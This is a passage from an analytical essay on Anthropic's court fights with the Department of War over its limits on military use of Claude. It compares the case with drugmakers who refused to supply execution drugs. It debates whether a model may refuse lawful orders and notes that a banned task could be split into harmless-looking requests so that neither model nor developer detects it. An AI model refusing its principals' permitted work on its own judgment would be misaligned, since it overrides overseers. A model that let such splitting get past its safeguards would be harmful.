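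Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, agreed with Lin that officials can't end judicial review by invoking national security, but thought she gave too little weight to commanders' need for certainty. That need is a reasonable argument for replacing Anthropic, which Lin's order allowed the department to do, but it doesn't explain why the department needed to call the company a potential saboteur.

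### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Under the 2018 act, a company has 60 days after notice of its exclusion to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its challenge on 9 March, the same day it sued in California. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court thought that financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war.

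At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas asked Anthropic's lawyer to put aside the government's rhetoric and the fear of a remote shutdown, and said the department would still be worried because "the model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that unpredictability is not unique to Claude. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

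Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He held that a company can be a supply chain risk under the 2018 act even if it has no bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Katsas based this conclusion on the meanings of two verbs. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a developer that shapes a model not to perform a task the department wants has manipulated the model to deny its function.

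Anthropic presented evidence that it can't change a model already in use. This did not persuade the majority, because the department will want newer models and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains one. Katsas wrote that the department can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

This is the majority's best argument. With each new model, Anthropic could build in limits that had existed only in a contract, and tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But the department can decline to install a model it doesn't trust, and OpenAI or Google could hide a limit in the same way. The main difference was that Anthropic had said openly what it would not allow, which should make its behaviour easier to anticipate.

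Katsas also gave the department more leeway than Lin did on alternatives and procedure. He accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of checking every contractor's use of Claude. He thought the need for speed justified excluding Anthropic before hearing from it. He considered any failure to give earlier notice harmless because the department sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, received a reply and refused on 3 June to change its decision.

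That later review had some value, but probably less than a hearing beforehand would have had. Hegseth had already told the public on 27 February, "This decision is final," and an official who has said that will find it hard to admit a mistake three months later.

On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting regulation.

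### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson thought Anthropic did not fit even the broader definition. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read it as referring to the same kind of conduct. She concluded from this and from the act's legislative history that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", in a passage quoted by CCIA. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and asked the department to agree to them.

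She also worried that, under the majority's reading, whichever supplier replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed briefs supporting Anthropic, shares this concern. It believes the ruling could let the government use a law against malicious foreign spying to coerce contractors.

The majority had some support in the text. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the earlier law had "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it had "subvert", and courts usually assume that a change in wording changes the meaning. But the new wording could be broader without covering an open disagreement over terms. It would cover, for example, a criminal gang or a dishonest employee who secretly tampered with a system without being an adversary of the United States. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking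 for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The majority's definition is also too broad to limit the secretary much. Every AI developer shapes its models, and most train them to refuse some requests. If that is enough to create a supply chain risk, nearly every developer qualifies, and the secretary can choose which ones to exclude. Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better and still lets the department stop buying Claude.

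### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on separate designations. The department itself had told the appeals court that they were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex (2026). Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute, but that they did not control a case under the 2018 act.

Suppose the lakeside town has an old bylaw against buying from enemies who might sabotage its equipment, and a newer one against buying from anybody who might alter a product so that it doesn't work. The bait company has openly refused to let the town use its bait near the school. The company would win under the old bylaw, because nobody could sensibly call an open refusal sabotage by an enemy. It could lose under the newer one if a judge read that bylaw literally and decided that the company could change next year's recipe so that the bait did nothing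 near the school.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin was judging the president's order and Hegseth's commercial ban as well as a designation, so she had more evidence of punishment. But both courts considered Michael's memorandum, and they disagreed about what had motivated the department and whether it needed to act before hearing from Anthropic.

Lin's ruling removes the government-wide ban and lets military contractors use Claude in their other business. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's information systems, whether the department or a contractor would install it. Some parts of the government had meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

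On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The court had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

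### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for OpenAI's models. In a memorandum to Anthropic's staff, which The Information later published, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. His account calls for some caution because he was writing about a rival that had just gained at his company's expense.

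Unlike Anthropic's contractual limits, a technical safeguard can block a request, but it is less suited to preventing mass surveillance. A model may receive only a request to search some location records, with nothing to indicate that the search is one of millions.

In April, Google agreed to a clause allowing the government any lawful use of its models. This is weak evidence that the clause is reasonable, because Google signed after the government had shown what it might do to a supplier that refused.

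### What Congress and the courts left open

Neither supply chain statute governs what the military may do with AI. Congress has come closest to setting such a limit in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, not a detailed ban, but it applies whichever company supplies the software.

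Anthropic's limits would be largely unnecessary if Congress prohibited mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a supplier's refusal to allow them would be harder to defend if Congress expressly approved them.

The courts did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were legitimate. Hegseth had raised that question in his post when he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". Lin could have agreed with him and still ruled against the government, because the department could have kept control of its decisions by buying from someone else. Katsas could have upheld the exclusion even if he approved of both limits, since on his reading of the 2018 act a supplier's reasons don't matter.

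## What the execution-drug record implies for AI developers' limits

Commentators on Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War have compared the company to aircraft makers and to a private builder of nuclear weapons, but hardly ever to the makers of execution drugs. The Daily Economy's *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon* comes closest, saying that a pharmaceutical company "may set conditions on distribution", but it does not mention executions. The detailed comparison below is therefore original, and the advocates quoted in it might not accept it.

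### How the two cases differ

| Feature | Execution drugs | Anthropic's two limits | Effect on the case for Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public approval of the specific use | Legislatures enacted lethal injection; Nebraska's voters restored the death penalty | Neither Congress nor voters have specifically approved either use | Strengthens it |
| Narrowness of the limit | One use that everyone recognises | Two uses with disputed boundaries | Mixed |
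| Substitutability | One American maker of thiopental; by 2016 all 25 approved makers of potential execution drugs objected | Several rivals, but months to switch | Strengthens it |
| Control after the sale | The maker cannot change the drug | Anthropic trains each new model | Weakens it |
| Enforcement | Checks on distributors and buyers, and lawsuits | A contract, with no view of the use | Mixed |
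| Visibility | Public execution, often a secret supplier | Well-known supplier, often a classified use | Mixed |
| Who suffers from a workaround | Prisoners, and potentially patients | Civilians, troops and people under surveillance | Weakens it if the replacement is worse |

The complaint that a supplier is overruling the public depends most on whether the public approved the use and whether the government can get a substitute. A supplier overrules the public only if the public has made a decision and the refusal obstructs it.

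Legislators had enacted the death penalty when drugmakers withheld their products from executions, but Anthropic's critics can't point to a comparable vote on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Few laws limit what the government may do with AI, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), so some uses may be legal even if they are very unpopular. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use their tools however it wants. Although a poll has no legal force, this one makes it harder to argue that Anthropic was defying the public.

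Anthropic's limits also left the government with nearly everything it wanted. The military could use Claude for a range of deadly work that the company's public policy forbids, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. But Anthropic's limits are less clear than a ban on use in executions, because people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. In a passage that Wiblin discusses, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to judge who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that keeps a say over those judgments has more power than the short list of banned uses suggests.

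The government's strongest point is that Anthropic keeps shaping the product. Pfizer cannot alter a vial once it reaches Texas, and Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but Anthropic can build limits into each new release, as the D.C. Circuit stressed. The model itself may also decline a task, which a drug cannot do. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI suggested that this might lead the government to use the Defense Production Act to order Anthropic to retrain Claude, which would be much more intrusive than ordering more pentobarbital.

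Drugmakers had better means of enforcing their limits than AI developers have. Robert Dunham of the Death Penalty Information Center explained in Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* that a distributor that broke Pfizer's rules could lose the right to sell any Pfizer medicine. Even so, two companies suspected Arkansas of holding their drugs and did not know how it had got them (Mukherjee 2017). Enforcing limits on military AI depends, according to an article in Lawfare, on whatever technical controls the vendor keeps after installation, and Anthropic had none. A limit is hard to call a veto when the supplier can't tell whether the buyer is obeying it, but such a limit also gives the public little protection.

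States announce executions and let witnesses watch, but many hide who supplied the drug. With military AI, the public knows who supplies it but often cannot see how the government uses it. Voters can't punish officials for surveillance they never hear about, which is a good reason to have some check besides elections. It is a weaker reason to make the supplier that check, since Anthropic could not see the surveillance either.

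A supplier that refuses to provide a product also has to consider what the buyer will use instead. Some states that lost thiopental turned to worse drugs. If Anthropic is right that Claude is too unreliable to select targets, a less reliable model would kill more people by mistake. The department would be mainly responsible for choosing that model, but a company that refuses in order to prevent deaths needs some reason to think the replacement won't cause more.

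### Workarounds for AI limits

| Workaround for execution drugs | AI counterpart | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Another seller | Another AI vendor | Yes |
| A compounding pharmacy | An open-weight model that the government runs itself | No confirmed case of one replacing Claude |
| Laws hiding the supplier | Secret contract terms | Partly, though the secrecy is older than the dispute |
| Using up old stock | Running a model already installed | Yes |
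| Misleading the seller | Disguising what a request is for | No known case |
| No known equivalent | A standard clause accepting all lawful uses | Yes |

The department quickly found another vendor. The day before Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that OpenAI would push for the same two limits, Fortune reported. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the next day. After a backlash, Altman admitted that the agreement looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and tried to amend it, according to Chatham House.

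Replacing Claude took longer than signing the contract. American forces were still using it at Central Command, their Middle East headquarters, when they struck Iran the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, according to Quartz. Prisons likewise kept using drugs they already had after a manufacturer cut them off. But the military was getting around the president's order, not Anthropic's limits, since Anthropic had no objection to planning strikes.

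The closest equivalent of a compounding pharmacy is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that such models suit governments because no vendor can withdraw them. In late 2026 they were still some months behind the best commercial models, contrary to Grogan's claim that they have caught up. The leading open-weight models were also Chinese, so an American defence department would have reasons to avoid them.

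Surveillance may not need the best models, however. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of having a model examine one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras. That is about 3.2 million frames per camera each year. At 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, the annual cost is about $315 per camera, or roughly $30 billion in total. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year and open models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028. If he is right, Anthropic's surveillance limit can delay a determined government but not stop it for long.

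Secrecy is harder to compare because states hid drug sellers' names to protect the sellers from publicity, whereas military contracts were secret long before anyone objected to an AI clause, mostly to protect operations. The effect is still similar, because a supplier that drops its limits in a classified contract avoids having to explain itself to customers and staff.

Some prison officials misled drug sellers to obtain execution drugs. An agency could similarly disguise a prohibited task by splitting it into thousands of requests that look harmless, and both the model and its developer might fail to detect it.

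No state appears to have required drugmakers to supply its execution chamber as a condition of selling to its public hospitals. Hegseth's January order came close to this by requiring "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others have since agreed to such terms. All 25 drugmakers had refused the disputed use, but most of the large AI suppliers accepted it, so the department has little need for the more desperate workarounds that prisons tried.

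### Should military suppliers defer to accountable officials?

In his statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He wants people accountable to the public, not profit-seeking companies, to define the terms of war. *Should People Be Free To Deal With the Department of War?* quotes the political scientist Amy Zegart, who raised a similar concern about a company "elected by nobody", and replies that Anthropic was only stating its own limits and that the Pentagon was free to find another supplier.

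Nebraska's experience gives Thayer some support. Its voters had restored the death penalty, but officials could hardly find anyone to sell them the drugs. If every AI developer refused the same lawful use, officials could fairly complain that elections no longer settled the question. But executions reached 47 in 2025, nine years after the last approved manufacturer declared its opposition. Even a nearly unanimous refusal did not stop determined officials, so "veto" overstates the power of one developer with several rivals.

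The execution cases also cast doubt on how accountable the officials are. States hid their suppliers, skipped tests and misled sellers, and voters often learned of it only through lawsuits and leaks. The case for deferring to officials depends on voters being able to judge what they do. Voters will find it harder to judge the use of a classified AI system than an execution, so Thayer's argument would be stronger if it included a demand for more disclosure.

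His practical concern about dependence is more persuasive. Procurement law doesn't settle it, because a restriction can be legal and still be one that a commander should refuse. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) calls the belief that contractors may not restrict government use a "fundamental misunderstanding" of that law, because restrictions depend on the type of contract and the terms the parties agree to.

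The execution-drug record does not show how much delay a military can tolerate. A prison without pentobarbital can postpone an execution by a month, with the delay itself as the main consequence, but an air-defence crew cannot wait. The loss of Starlink around Kherson is a better precedent for the danger of delay in combat, and it is a reason to settle limits before troops depend on a product.

### The right to refuse and the right to walk away

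Tuccille (2026), in *The Federal Government's Crusade Against Anthropic Raises First Amendment Concerns*, argues that sellers may choose their customers and set conditions, just as buyers may choose their sellers. In Tuccille's view, officials overstep when they use government power to punish a business that won't sell them what they want. The Argument's *Anthropic and the right to say no* bases a similar conclusion on individuals' freedom to decide how to spend their time and what to sell.

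States mostly treated drugmakers this way. Missouri, Arkansas, Nevada and Nebraska all clashed with drug companies over executions. They looked for other sellers, changed drugs or fought over particular vials in court, and none is known to have retaliated by banning a company's other medicines from its hospitals. Punishing the companies would have done little to help the states carry out executions and could have hurt patients.

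The law may protect this principle less fully than Tuccille would like. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) distinguishes criticising the government from refusing to take part in what it does. A refusal may express a conviction about complicity, but it is conduct, not speech, which is why Hobby Lobby relied mainly on a religious freedom statute. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism. A company that refused without criticising the government publicly might have a weaker free-speech claim, though it would not deserve punishment any more than Anthropic did.

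The line between ending a contract and punishing the supplier is also hard to draw. A department that no longer wants Claude can reasonably ask its contractors to keep Claude out of the systems they build for it. But the Dwarkesh Podcast episode raises the problem that AI may soon help write and maintain almost everything a contractor sells. Even a limited exclusion would then force companies to choose between the Pentagon and their AI provider, and many might drop the Pentagon.

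Drugmakers also used secondary pressure when they cut off, or threatened to cut off, distributors that supplied prisons. But those distributors had agreed to the rules in advance, while the companies that Hegseth told to stop dealing with Anthropic had made no such promise. An exclusion is easier to justify if it follows from terms the excluded company accepted and covers only the buyer's own work.

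Tuccille's position is strongest when the government has other sellers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* concedes that the strategic importance of AI might matter if Anthropic had no competitors. The Daily Economy's article, by contrast, regrets that AI companies did not form a "united industry front" to defend private ethical limits. Such a front would have protected Anthropic from retaliation, but it would also have put the Pentagon in Nebraska's position. People who defend refusal because the government can buy elsewhere should be wary of campaigns to make every seller refuse.

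### When the law lags and machines replace people who might refuse

Amodei thinks developers should enforce some limits themselves. EFF, a digital rights group, also urged Anthropic to keep both limits. One of Amodei's reasons is that AI lets the government do much more with what the law already allows. *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the example of conversations on street corners. Amodei thinks the Constitution would probably let the government record all of them, which used to be pointless because nobody could listen to so much. AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

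The department's assurance that mass surveillance is already illegal is only partly reassuring. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency collected practically every American's phone records under a law allowing it to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials called the programme lawful for years. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) add that making "all lawful use" a universal rule would risk widespread violations of human rights law and the laws of war. A developer that accepted the rule for every government would be in the same position as a camera company asked to supply South Africa's passbooks.

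Execution drugs give this argument little support, because there was no gap in the law. Legislators voted for lethal injection knowing that it would kill people, so a drugmaker can't claim that nobody has considered the matter. It can still object that executions are wrong or that medicines are for healing.

Amodei's other reason is that AI would remove a check on repression. He writes that governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that this limits how repressive autocracies can be because people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Patel gives two examples of people who refused. East German border guards did not shoot when crowds came to the Berlin Wall in 1989. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, broke protocol by not reporting a warning of incoming American missiles that he judged to be false.

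A calculation with invented numbers shows what a government gains by replacing such people. Suppose an order to fire on protesters needs 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the soldiers are replaced by 100 copies of an AI model that is just as likely to refuse as one soldier, and the copies all respond in the same way, the chance of any refusal falls to 2 per cent. One refusal might not stop the shooting, but it could delay it, warn others or produce a witness.

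The same calculation explains why an army would worry about a model that can refuse. If the model refuses, all 100 copies refuse together, and perhaps every other copy in the armed forces does too. A developer's training decision could therefore affect every post, rather than the single post affected by a soldier's conscience. The model could also be wrong to refuse, or could refuse a lawful order to protect people.

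Executions provide some evidence that human reluctance tests how much a government wants something. Most doctors' refusal to take part made executions harder without ending them, and such obstacles seem to have mattered most where officials were already half-hearted. A drug does not remove that test, because someone still has to insert the needle. A weapon that chooses and attacks its own targets could remove it completely, and the drugmakers' record cannot show what would happen then.

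According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026), keeping a person in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, only partly addresses the danger. AI-supported software helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, a rate that would give one officer less than 90 seconds to approve each strike. Many independent people with time to object are a better safeguard than a single person approving strikes.

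This is a strong argument for limiting autonomous weapons, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic write the limit. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the dangers and notes that they lack the legitimacy of a state. He wants legislation on surveillance, or even a constitutional amendment. His argument supports a developer's limit mainly as a temporary measure, which the developer should give up once public rules impose the same restrictions.

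### Leaving the limits to the legislature

An article in Tech Policy Press calls the present arrangement "reverse regulation" because private firms set the terms on which public institutions may use a critical technology. The Lawfare article on "regulation by contract" adds that a contract binds only the parties who signed it and is made without the public deliberation that goes into a statute.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, applies this criticism to the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the values it wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic told Time magazine that its military models would not necessarily be trained on the same document. In the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had to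 rely entirely on its contract. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company, but argues that the choice of bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

Abiri also argues that a thoughtful corporate charter can make questions look settled when the public has never debated them. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI model. The public's version and the company's overlapped by roughly half. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri objects that the 2026 document ignores the experiment.

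The experiment shows that public participation can produce a different and workable charter. It doesn't show that this charter would have democratic authority, since the 1,000 invited participants were not a legislature and had no mandate from voters. Abiri's criticism applies more strongly to a company that claims to decide how AI should behave for everyone than to one that declines a particular job. Pfizer never claimed that its sales policy settled whether Texas may execute people. Anthropic could say the same about its two limits, but less easily about a charter that shapes a model's answers around the world.

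Among the execution cases, Europe's export controls are the best evidence for public rules, because exporters could check a list to see which drugs were covered. But several American legislatures responded to the shortages by hiding suppliers' names or authorising other execution methods, so legislators who take up military AI might also loosen the rules. Those who want public rules to set the limits have to accept that result if they lose the vote.

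Legislation approving a use would not end every refusal. Drugmakers kept refusing to supply execution drugs even though statutes authorized the death penalty, and no court ordered them to. If Congress expressly approved autonomous weapons, a developer could still refuse to take part, but it could no longer justify its refusal by saying that the law had yet to address them.

Legislation is also harder to write for AI. A death penalty statute can name a method that stays in place for decades. O'Keefe points out that putting an AI system into government involves countless choices that Congress cannot regulate well in advance, so he would have Congress approve major deployments individually. Chatham House notes that treaties govern nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, but expects contracts to keep governing AI until a crisis forces a change. A developer that wants to act responsibly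 in the meantime can't simply wait for Congress, because signing an "all lawful uses" clause is also a choice.

### The same limit with the politics reversed

People find it easier to admire a supplier's refusal when they dislike the use. Patel tests this by imagining that a Democratic administration depends on Starlink and Elon Musk reserves the right to cancel its service if he decides the administration is fighting a war Congress has not authorised. Patel thinks no military could accept this condition, even though it sounds reasonable.

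In another invented case, a company called Tallis makes the only AI model that can reliably trace money through chains of shell companies. The tax agency wants to use it to audit every wealthy household in the country. The law allows such audits, though Congress has never considered auditing all these households at once. Tallis sells the agency its model for all other work but bars this use because its founders consider mass audits an abuse of power. Its nearest rival is a year behind. Readers who dislike the tax agency can substitute a use they support, such as finding people who have overstayed their visas.

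Tallis can use most of Anthropic's arguments. It can argue that legislators wrote the tax laws when auditors could examine only a small share of returns, that the model could make false accusations, and that it might follow an order to target a minister's enemies that a human auditor might refuse. Tallis can also point out that its limit covers only one use. A reader who supported Anthropic but wants to condemn Tallis has to find a difference between the two cases other than approval of the audits.

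One possible difference is that Tallis has no competitor, so its refusal blocks the audits for a year. A reader who relies on this difference should stop calling the refusal illegitimate if three good rivals appear, even if the founders' views still seem wrong. Another possible difference is that mass surveillance can help officials find and intimidate their opponents, which weakens voters' power to remove them, while audits normally leave that power intact. Tallis would answer that officials can aim audits at opponents too. The reader would then have to show that audits are less likely to be misused this way, or that courts can correct the misuse more easily.

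The same test applies to the government's response. Suppose the president orders every federal contractor to stop doing business with Tallis. Anyone who judged that treatment of Anthropic to be fair or abusive should judge it the same way here, even if they cannot stand Tallis's founders.
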